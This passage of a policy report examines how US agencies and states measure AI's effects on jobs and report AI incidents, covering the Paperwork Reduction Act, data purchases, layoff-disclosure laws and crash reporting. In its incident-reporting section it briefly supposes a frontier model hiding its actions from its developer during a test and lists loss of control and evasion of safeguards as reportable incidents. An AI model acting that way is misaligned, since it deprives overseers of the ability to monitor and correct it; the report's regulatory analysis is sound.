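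*Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the adverse-inference clause as covering any inference from a company's participation, but the bill itself protects only companies that decline to participate. It does not promise that regulators will ignore embarrassing figures a company submits, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to submit any.

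The bill's supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026). Their backing makes it more likely that the largest developers would take part. Their support is unsurprising because the bill lets each of them decide what to submit. Another supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, called the bill an important first step but said "we cannot stop there".

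### Does the Paperwork Reduction Act still apply?

S. 4476 contains no exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA), so a standard reporting form for ten or more companies would need clearance even though reporting is voluntary. The form would probably need clearance even if fewer than ten companies took part, because OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in a rule of general application as reaching ten or more persons, and the department would set its task categories through such a rule.

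The extra delay could still be small. When an agency includes an information collection in a proposed rule, it sends the collection to OMB at the same time, and the public comments on both together. S. 4476 gives the department 180 days to issue regulations, as well as non-binding guidance on reporting formats. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department cleared its form alongside the regulations, companies could start reporting on 30 June. If the department finished its guidance before starting ordinary clearance, companies could not start reporting until 29 September at the earliest.

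The bill's own 91-day rule would delay the figures more than clearance would, because it would apply to every submission, while clearance would mainly delay the first. A company that reported on 29 September could include no data from after 30 June. The rule presumably protects commercially sensitive information, but it means data that developers can see almost immediately would come out months later than the results of BTOS, the Census Bureau's business survey.

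Updating the task categories would also be slow. If people began using AI for work that fit none of the existing categories, the department would have to propose a new one, take comments and issue a final rule. The Census Bureau, by contrast, revised its AI questions after testing them and did not need another round of public comment.

### When an agency asks only a few developers

An agency that wants to avoid clearance might question fewer than ten companies. Under OMB's regulations, everyone who receives the same request within 12 months counts, so asking six developers in March and four more in October would bring the total to ten. Separately incorporated subsidiaries also count if the parent company is likely to pass the request on to them, but employees who help with the answer do not.

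The PRA covers only identical questions, so requests that differ in substance are not counted together toward its threshold of ten respondents. The Labor Department could therefore negotiate a different set of data with each of its 41 partners without OMB's approval, but would need approval to send the same template to ten of them. A request for LinkedIn's job postings and one for OpenAI's usage figures are plainly different. But the more the department standardises its requests so that it can combine the answers, the stronger the case that it needs approval.

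OMB presumes that a request addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry involves ten or more persons, even if the agency has written to only six. Without this presumption, an agency could question an entire industry without review if the industry had fewer than ten members.

Whether the presumption applies to AI depends on how the agency defines the industry. Six developers of the most advanced models might be nearly all the companies in that business, but they are a tiny fraction of the companies that sell AI products. An agency could argue for the wider definition. It could also try to rebut the presumption by showing that the industry has fewer than ten members, although under some agencies' guides the presumption applies even then. Agency lawyers read the PRA cautiously, so many agencies would probably seek clearance anyway.

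### Buying data

Paying for data gives an agency an enforceable right to receive them, which a memorandum of understanding usually doesn't. The contract can set delivery dates, require documentation and oblige the seller to announce changes in method. BLS already buys data for its consumer price index. Since 2022 it has used J.D. Power's records of car sales instead of collecting new-car prices itself.

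The PRA also has little effect on such purchases, because an agency that buys records a payroll company already keeps for its own business is not asking ten or more people for information. If the agency instead pays a polling firm to ask employers new questions, it sponsors the survey and needs clearance as if its own staff had sent it.

Purchases must instead follow a 1984 law and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing code, which normally require federal agencies to let all qualified sellers compete for a contract. Simpler procedures cover purchases of up to $350,000. Above that, an agency that wants to buy from one particular company generally has to explain in writing why no other would do, get the explanation approved and publish it. A company that loses out can protest to GAO, Congress's audit office, which has 100 days to decide. The review usually suspends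 the contract. One protest could take longer than the minimum clearance period for a new survey.

Competition works less well for data than for office furniture because one supplier's data can't simply replace another's. If BLS wanted monthly payroll records by age and occupation, those from ADP, UKG and Workday would show different trends even if all three companies met the specification, because they serve different employers. BLS might choose the cheapest offer, publish a series for five years, the usual limit for such a contract, and then have to hold a new competition. If another company won, nobody could tell how much of the next change in the series came from AI and how much from the switch to a different set of employers.

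Buying from a single source avoids this break but makes the agency dependent on the seller. Once a published series relies on one company's records, the company can raise its price at renewal. It could also redesign its product, lose a large client or leave the market. BLS could reduce the risk by keeping its own small survey as a check, though it would then pay for both.

Licence terms can be just as restrictive. Data companies usually license their records instead of selling them, and a licence may forbid the customer to match the records with other files or publish detailed figures, both of which a statistical agency needs to do. The agency also has to explain its methods, which a seller may regard as trade secrets. Some standard commercial terms conflict with federal law. For example, many licences require the customer to cover the seller's legal losses, but an agency generally cannot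 promise to pay an unlimited sum that Congress has not appropriated. The agency's lawyers have to negotiate such terms out of the licence, which takes time even when the seller is willing.

Privacy law matters most when the agency buys records on individuals, such as payroll records with names or Social Security numbers. A monthly total of companies that pay for AI services contains no personal information. The Privacy Act applies if the agency files the records it buys under people's names. The agency must also assess the privacy risks when it routinely adds commercial data on individuals to its own systems.

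In late 2024, OMB asked the public whether agencies should do more about the data they buy for AI systems and other purposes. FEDweek's *OMB Requests Input on Agency Use of Commercially Available Information in AI* describes OMB's concern that people cannot easily find out how data brokers collect and process their information. The request did not forbid any purchases, and President Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that prompted it. In workforce statistics, OMB's concern applies most strongly to the records researchers would find most useful, because tracking a worker's pay over time requires an identifier for that worker.

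### The Federal Reserve's search for faster data

The Federal Reserve can buy data more freely than BLS. Its Board does not have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, pays its expenses without annual appropriations, and has OMB's permission to clear its own information collections. In July 2026, its chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced several task forces, including one to find new data sources. That task force is led by Raj Chetty of Harvard, Kevin Murphy of the University of Chicago and Doug McMillon, a former chief executive of Walmart. The Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026) describes the task force's aim as more accurate, timely and useful information for policymakers. A separate task force is studying the effects of AI on productivity and jobs.

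Warsh argues that company executives run their businesses on real-time information that needs little revision, while officials rely on old-fashioned surveys with poor response rates. Axios' *A different way to view the Fed* (2026) makes a similar case, based on conversations with retailers and regional banks. Morning Consult, which has a commercial interest because it sells survey data, also quotes Warsh's criticism approvingly. But the comparison with executives is a bit unfair. Walmart needs to know what its own shops sold yesterday, while a central bank also has to learn about shops that closed, workers who never found a job and firms that do not sell their data.

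Before the task force began, the Fed's interest-rate committee was already consulting private and alternative sources in real time alongside official statistics, according to Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations*. Warsh does not want to discard the official figures. When a reporter asked whether he planned to fully revamp the national accounts, he answered "In a word, no", according to the Miami Herald. Coinlive reported that he expected an initial framework in the autumn and hoped most or all of the task forces would finish by the end of 2026.

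The Fed's freedom would be of limited help to BLS, because the two agencies need data for different purposes. The Federal Reserve's *Task Forces* (2026) explains that the task forces report their findings to the interest-rate committee. Its members can use a confidential payroll series as one piece of evidence among many and drop it if it proves unreliable. BLS has to publish figures that other people can check, and keep producing them for years.

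### Making companies report

Compulsory reporting would reach companies that neither volunteer data nor want to sell them. Warner supports both compulsory and voluntary reporting. In 2025 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108. It would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining that were substantially due to AI. The Labor Department would then publish quarterly reports and the underlying data, according to The Conference Board. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026.

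Another Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would encourage companies to share data on AI adoption but require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The reports under either bill would probably need clearance unless Congress exempted them.

States have moved faster. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes laws and rules in New York, California and Connecticut that all build on the notices employers must file before mass layoffs under federal and state Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws. California left its size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. In June 2026, New York's legislature also passed a separate bill requiring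 annual reports (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 27 August, when its sponsors and several unions urged her to do so.

| State measure | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff-notice question | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
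| New York AI Labor Information Act | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, and positions left unfilled, every year | Passed in June 2026; unsigned on 27 August |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed on 30 September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | In effect since October 2026 |

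The differences in wording will make the states' data hard to compare. An employer that replaced clerks with a simple scanning system should answer yes in New York even if the system used no AI. New York also asks whether technology contributed to a layoff, while California asks whether it caused one. Carol Rogers, an Indiana research director, urged senators at a hearing on the PREPARE Act to set common definitions so that people could "compare apples to apples".

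### No employer in New York answered yes

New York's question shows how quickly a government can act without federal clearance, which the PRA does not require of states. Hochul told her labour department in January 2025 to collect more information about AI, and the question appeared on the form in March, according to National Law Review.

But the answers have not been informative. About a year after the change, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and none had marked technology as a cause. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among those companies, and all three have discussed adopting AI. Giella reported in December 2026 that there were still no notices citing AI, but did not give a newer count of filings.

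Private counts of the reasons companies announce for job cuts look very different. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694, or about 5 percent.

None of the 160 companies answered yes. If 5 percent of them should have, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 3,700. But Challenger counts jobs rather than companies, and a few very large companies may account for most of the cuts attributed to AI, so the share of companies that should have answered yes could be lower. If AI contributed to layoffs at only 1 percent of the companies that filed, the chance of no yes answers would be about 1 in 5. The New York result therefore makes it unlikely that AI was both a common cause of layoffs at these companies and accurately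 reported, but it may still have been a rare cause.

A company can look innovative by telling investors that AI made a job cut possible, but it gains no such benefit from telling a state labour department. The Congressional Research Service suggests that companies may also understate AI's role because they worry about proposals to tax it. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that New York's form makes the question about AI compulsory. But a compulsory answer is of little use if officials cannot tell whether it is true. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" unless employers get clearer guidance on what counts.

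### Can employers know the answer?

Even an honest employer may struggle with the question. Suppose a bank plans to cut 300 back-office jobs. It has bought software that processes loan applications, demand for loans has fallen, and it is moving some work to a cheaper city. In New York it should answer yes, because technology contributed, but a reader might then attribute all 300 cuts to automation. Under the Clarity Act it would have to decide how many of the cuts were "substantially due" to AI. If the fall in demand persuaded managers to install the software sooner, there may be no correct way to divide the cuts among the causes.

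AI can also lead to job losses without doing the work itself. Technology companies are spending heavily on AI, and some have cut staff at the same time. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* quotes Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm as saying that even where AI is not replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". A company that lays off recruiters to pay for computer chips might reasonably answer no on New York's form and still cite AI in its announcement. Both statements could be true because they would use different definitions.

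Even if employers completed every layoff notice accurately, the notices would also miss some of the most likely effects. In New York an employer has to file for a layoff of at least 250 full-time workers, or of at least 25 if they make up a third of the staff at a site. An employer with 1,000 workers at a site could dismiss 100 of them without filing, and it would not have to file if it stopped hiring graduates. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, told senators at the July hearing that the evidence on young workers in exposed jobs fits slower hiring better than layoffs.

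New York's proposed annual reports would cover more of AI's effects on jobs than layoff notices do. Companies would report how many positions they chose not to refill because of AI, how many people it displaced and how many jobs it created. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says the state would publish the results by sector, region and business size. The bill covers publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, so it would include many that never file a layoff notice. But to answer any of the employment questions, employers would still have to identify which changes AI caused.

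Legal requirements are better suited to facts that employers already record. A law firm knows how many paralegals it employed in March and June, even if it cannot separate the effect of AI from the loss of a client. Washington State already collects workers' occupations for nearly all its wage records. The Congressional Research Service concludes that measuring AI's effects requires data on adoption, on changes in what workers do and on employment by occupation. Employers can supply much of this without explaining why any particular person lost a job.

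AI developers' usage data could cover part of the rest, but under S. 4476 researchers could not link the data to individual employers. They would have to compare places instead, for example by checking whether programming jobs fell faster in cities where people used AI more for coding. Such comparisons would be weaker than following the same firms before and after adoption, because the cities that adopt AI fastest are often technology centres with other problems that could also reduce programming jobs.

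## Should AI incidents be reported by law?

A law can easily make employers report how many staff they have, because they already count them, but nobody keeps a similar count of the harm that AI causes. Someone has to notice each incident, connect it to AI and tell an official, and the person best placed to do so often works for the company that might have to pay for the damage.

### Why incidents are harder to count than adoption

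Definitions of an incident differ far more than the Census Bureau's definitions of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts any event in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, even if the harm is only to someone's rights. California's SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists these incidents as unauthorised tampering, loss of control, deliberate evasion of safeguards and the realisation of a catastrophic risk. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

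If a chatbot told a diabetic to take too much insulin and she ended up in hospital, the OECD's definition of an incident would cover it, but California's almost certainly would not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require a report only if the software counted as a medical device. California might require a report if a model hid its actions from its developer during a test, even though this would hurt nobody. Adding up the totals from different laws would therefore produce a meaningless number.

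Incident counts also lack a denominator, because a report records a failure without showing how often the same system worked. The Census Bureau can publish the share of firms that use AI because it knows how many answered its business survey. Airlines report their flights to the US government, which can then calculate accidents per departure, but AI developers have no general duty to report how much people use their products. If reports of dangerous medical advice doubled in a year when medical conversations with chatbots tripled, the published count would make chatbots look more dangerous even though the risk per conversation had fallen by a third.

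Liability gives companies a reason to leave details out of incident reports. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

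### Five reporting systems compared

| System and start date | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order for automated driving; June 2021 | 106 named carmakers, developers and operators | A crash within 30 seconds of automation being in use, if it is serious enough | Five days after the company learns of it; monthly for minor damage | NHTSA | A monthly file of individual crashes, with some details removed |
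| US medical-device reports; 1984 | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | A device may have caused a death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so if it happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, five working days if urgent; ten working days for hospitals | FDA, and the manufacturer when a hospital reports | Individual reports, without patients' identities |
| California SB 53; January 2026 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials | A yearly anonymised summary |
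| New York RAISE Act; due January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73; August 2026 on paper | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; ten for a death; two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | National regulators | Article 73 requires no public database |

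Only the crash order and the device reports had produced public data by December 2026. California does not have to publish its first summary until 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 covers only AI that the EU classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. It has little effect until the high-risk rules apply, and the EU has moved to postpone them until at least December 2027. A separate article has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

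### The crash order from 2021 to 2026

Before 2021, NHTSA's early-warning rules required quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but only when someone alleged a defect. The reports did not identify vehicles with automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency already had the power to make companies answer specific questions about safety, and its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on that power.

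The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. Automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving under set conditions.

The order needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA). NHTSA requested emergency clearance on 29 June 2021 and received six months' clearance the next day, according to the official record of NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). It began the ordinary process that September. NHTSA (2021) published the second notice on 29 December, shortly before the emergency clearance expired, and OMB granted a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. The ordinary process took about a year and a half, but companies had been filing reports since the summer of 2021.

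Public comment eventually changed the order. In November 2021 the carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators (2021), asked for five days instead of one to report the worst crashes. NHTSA kept the one-day deadline when it revised the order in 2023, but it gave companies five days for some less serious crashes and changed the definition of "engaged", as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. NHTSA did not extend the deadline for the worst crashes to five days until April 2025.

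By then, Reuters had reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the order. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep it but criticised the new exclusions, which took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before the 2025 change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car towed away, with no other trigger | Reported | Not reported |
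| Stationary robotaxi hit by another car, about $300 of damage, no other trigger | Reported | Not reported |
| Level 2 crash involving a cyclist whom nobody hit, with no other trigger | Reported | Not reported |
| One crash known to two companies | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |
| A month without crashes | Company confirms there were none | No report |

A company's total could therefore fall after June 2025 solely because the rules changed. NHTSA publishes the earlier and later reports in separate files. It estimates that the changes and companies' greater experience have cut the time spent on reporting from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

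Electrek (2026) merged the two sets of files, removed duplicates, and found that Tesla had reported 207 Level 2 crashes for May 2026, its highest monthly total. Because the new reporting criteria are narrower, they cannot explain the increase, but more driving with the software switched on could.

NHTSA was late in renewing its clearance. It published the first notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), on 4 March 2026, two days before the third anniversary of OMB's approval. In that notice, NHTSA requested an "extension" of a current approval. By 26 May, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it was requesting a "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. If so, NHTSA's delay meant that a company that failed to report during the gap could have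 used the PRA as a defence.

The agency received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person, and left the order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a regulation. According to the law firm Sidley, that proposal was already on the Transportation Department's agenda in spring 2025. A regulation would be harder for a later administration to withdraw, though its reporting form would still need clearance.

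### Why the crash counts cannot rank companies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has shown how much work it takes to turn these reports into a crash rate. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without anything the researchers regarded as a crash. From the descriptions of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent to the police.

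Those 22 percent included 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had the most crashes of the three, but its crash rate without a human driver was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06. This rate can be calculated because Waymo publishes the distance its cars cover without a human driver, which was about 50 million miles in this period. Of its 89 crashes, 64 happened in that mode.

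Nobody can do the same calculation for Zoox, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. If Zoox had driven 5 million miles, its 10 crashes would give a rate of 2 per million, worse than Waymo's driverless rate. If it had driven 20 million, the rate would be 0.5, much better than Waymo's.

Even with mileage data, Level 2 crash figures would not be comparable, because carmakers differ in how much they know about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports (2026), citing federal crash investigators, says Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia only when investigators contacted it after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its driver-assistance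 system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data.

In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order, saying the order is an early warning of defects and not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is a fair account of the order's purpose, since one crash in which a car fails to detect a stopped fire engine may justify an investigation no matter how many miles the fleet has driven.

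The agency's other objection, that reporting mileage would add to the burden, is weaker. It expects 67 companies to report on automated driving systems. If each reported its mileage monthly, they would file 804 entries a year. Even if each entry took two hours, which is NHTSA's estimate for a full crash report, the total work would grow by only about 8 percent. IIHS would also like the figures broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising. That would take longer, but robotaxi companies track their vehicles closely enough to know both.

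### The case for compulsory reports

Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that companies won't volunteer their worst failures, and that regulators need to hear of them while the evidence is fresh. The crash order supports this argument. NHTSA credits the Level 2 reports with informing numerous investigations, and estimates that the whole system costs companies about $2.4 million a year in staff time, or roughly $22,000 each.

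Even when the law requires reporting, a company can report only the incidents it knows about. Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already includes information from any source, but a company that collects less crash data still has less to report. Consumer Reports' proposal would remove much of the advantage of collecting less. A similar rule for chatbots would be far more intrusive, because a developer would have to search private conversations for signs of harm.

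Compulsory reporting works best when the trigger is easy to observe, such as whether an airbag inflated. Deciding whether a model "lost control", or whether an AI hiring tool breached someone's rights, requires the company to make a legal and technical judgement about itself. SB 53's high thresholds limit pointless reports, but they may also mean that California receives almost no reports. The FDA's rules offer one way to encourage frankness, since a manufacturer can file a report without admitting that its device caused the harm.

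### The case for confidential reports of near misses

Supporters of voluntary reporting usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

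Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

An AI version could collect events that the laws in the table mostly don't cover. A hospital might report that a nurse caught a wrong dose suggested by software, or an engineer might report that an AI agent almost deleted a customer's records. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work, so a voluntary channel may be the only realistic way to get them.

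But the comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection from a penalty that could include losing her licence, and she might die if the next crew makes the same mistake. An AI engineer usually has no licence to protect and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. NASA's reports also can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to file them. Airlines must separately notify federal investigators of accidents, so the near-miss system supplements compulsory reporting. A purely voluntary AI scheme would be good for spreading lessons but almost useless for an official count.

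### The case for relying on the press

Press-based databases avoid most of these legal problems. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and its editors group news stories and other reports into incidents. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents and hazards in news coverage. Both cover every industry, and neither needs a legislature to define an incident or a company to report one.

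Their coverage is thin, however. By mid-2025 the AI Incident Database held little more than a thousand incidents across all kinds of AI. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA for automated driving systems alone. Most were minor, so journalists had good reason to ignore them. The more worrying omissions are harms that nobody sees, such as when faulty software rejects an applicant who never learns that a computer made the decision.

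Trends in press coverage are also hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. AI may have caused more harm, but people also used it more and newspapers wrote about it more.

Journalists sometimes depend on compulsory reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on NHTSA's files, as did Electrek's coverage of Tesla's record month. Public posts can also reveal a crash before the manufacturer knows of it, as happened to Ford. A regulator that receives compulsory reports should therefore keep checking them against the news, as NHTSA does.

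### Which legal barriers matter most

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) barely delayed the crash order, because OMB approved it in a day. The PRA did not apply to California's SB 53. The governor signed that law in September 2025, and companies had to comply three months later.

At the federal level, the lack of a reporting law is a bigger obstacle than PRA clearance. Congress has given NHTSA power over cars and the FDA power over medical devices, but no agency has a comparable duty to collect reports of harm from chatbots in general. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions, but when it sent such orders in September 2025, they were for a one-time study of how companion chatbots affect children, and they went to only seven companies, which kept the study below the PRA's threshold of ten.

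Disclosure law determines how much the public learns once a report exists. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. A reader needs these details to understand what went wrong. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had parts removed, and some companies had blanked out the whole text. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. That seems right for a description of how two cars collided, though a company may have a fair claim to hide its software's internal settings.

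California exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public gets only a yearly summary, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as anonymised and aggregated. Because there are so few frontier developers, even this summary might reveal which one had an incident, so officials may have to keep it vague. Confidentiality could encourage fuller reports, but an exemption from public-records law does not by itself keep a report out of a lawsuit.

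The state laws have a less certain future than the crash order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. NHTSA also wants consistent federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws on automated vehicles. A California bill, SB 572, instead proposed state crash reports that, according to a California Assembly analysis, would begin only if the federal order disappeared without a consistent replacement.

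SB 53 leaves room for a compromise by allowing California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, so that developers would not have to report twice. The federal rule can qualify even if California does not receive the reports. The state might then depend on a federal agency for information about incidents within its own borders. NHTSA already refuses to show states the confidential parts of its crash reports.

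## How much of the delay is caused by law?

Most of the proposals so far assume that laws slow the agencies down. Another explanation is that agencies lack money, staff and willing respondents, and that a well-funded agency could measure AI's effects quickly under present laws. Goldschlag comes close to this view. He wants Congress to lift some limits on data sharing, but argues that the surveys, records and expertise already exist and mainly need investment.

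### The case for blaming money and design

A rough sorting of Goldschlag's 11 recommendations supports him. Only two need permission to use restricted records (the occupations on tax returns and the New Hires directory). Two more need clearance for questions on surveys that don't yet ask about AI, and two depend on AI companies. The other five mostly need money or staff. For example, the Census Bureau already counts applications for the tax number that a new employer needs, and researchers have built a prototype that reads the applications to find start-ups working on AI. Turning the prototype into a regular series would require no new questions. It would also partly meet a request from Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, who, according to Roll Call, asked senators in July 2026 for a timely measure of new one-person businesses.

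The Census Bureau's two main business surveys are subject to the same census law, clearance rules and ban on identifying respondents, but the results of one come out much faster. The 2023 Annual Business Survey asked firms about their AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in autumn 2024, more than 20 months after that period ended. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of the period, so the results described firms that had barely encountered it. The Bureau publishes regular results from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey in about two weeks. This survey is faster because its form is short and asks for few exact figures.

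Goldschlag does not divide the annual survey's 20 months into clearance, fieldwork, processing and release, but even on a pessimistic guess, clearance took less than half of that time. If the Bureau began clearance in January 2023 and took the average nine months, it would have sent out the form in October 2023 and needed about another year to collect, process and release the answers. If it obtained clearance during 2022, clearance added nothing to the delay.

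An agency can also start publishing official figures later without any change in the law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used to publish state estimates from JOLTS, its survey of job openings and turnover, every month, but it now releases a full year of monthly estimates at once. The first annual release, *State Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), came out on 22 July 2026 and covered 2025. If layoffs rose in Texas in January 2026, the state figures will not show it until about July 2027, a delay of 18 months instead of about two.

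Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that the Census Bureau would hold a webinar on using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to follow state labour markets after this change. The indicators usually arrive sooner than the new annual figures, but they do not count job openings or distinguish layoffs from resignations.

A lapse in funding can leave a permanent gap in the data. During the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, BLS had to cancel its September report on state job openings, according to Wichita Liberty's *State Job Openings and Labor Turnover*. The household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate collected no answers for October.

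BLS had about $700 million for fiscal 2025, and the White House proposed cutting that by about 8 percent for 2026. By the start of 2026, BLS was also short of senior staff. The Census Bureau had about $1.4 billion in 2025, but much of its money goes to the ten-year census rather than business surveys. In April 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, led a letter asking appropriators to fund BLS's work on AI, according to his office's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*.

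Response rates are low too. About two-thirds of households answered the Current Population Survey in 2025, compared with about nine in ten in 2013. JOLTS samples about 21,000 workplaces, and just over a third of them complete the form each month. The BTOS response rate is only 10 to 15 percent.

Low response rates can delay reliable local estimates, though they don't delay national ones. In a state with 0.3 percent of the country's firms, a BTOS round would contact about 600 firms and hear from about 75. If 18 percent of those used AI, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. With a 60 percent response rate, it would be about 4 points. To get the same precision at the current response rate, the Bureau would have to combine five rounds, which takes ten weeks. That is nearly as long as the 13-week legal minimum for clearance, and analysts would face the wait with every new estimate.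 Combining rounds also would not correct the bias that arises if the firms that reply differ from those that don't.

### Where the time went in the BTOS supplement

The 2025–26 BTOS AI supplement is a better test because most of its dates are known. The table starts on 20 December 2024, 60 days before the first comment period closed.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 20 December 2024 to 29 May 2025 | 160 | 32% |
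| Finishing the questions and preparing to send them | 29 May to 17 November 2025 | 172 | 34% |
| Fieldwork | 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 83 | 17% |
| Processing and release | 8 February to 7 May 2026 | 88 | 17% |
| Total | | 503 | 100% |

Clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) took just under a third of the time, but abolishing clearance might have saved much less time than that, because testing kept the Bureau from finishing the form until July. An OMB directive requires such testing. Anyone who counts that directive as law could blame the law for all the time up to July, about 40 percent of the total.

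At least 109 days passed between the finished form and the first questionnaires, which is longer than the legal minimum for clearing a new survey. The shutdown covered 43 of those days, and fieldwork began five days after it ended. The Bureau also had to submit its final wording to OMB, and it is unclear how long OMB took to accept it. The rest of the gap has no obvious explanation.

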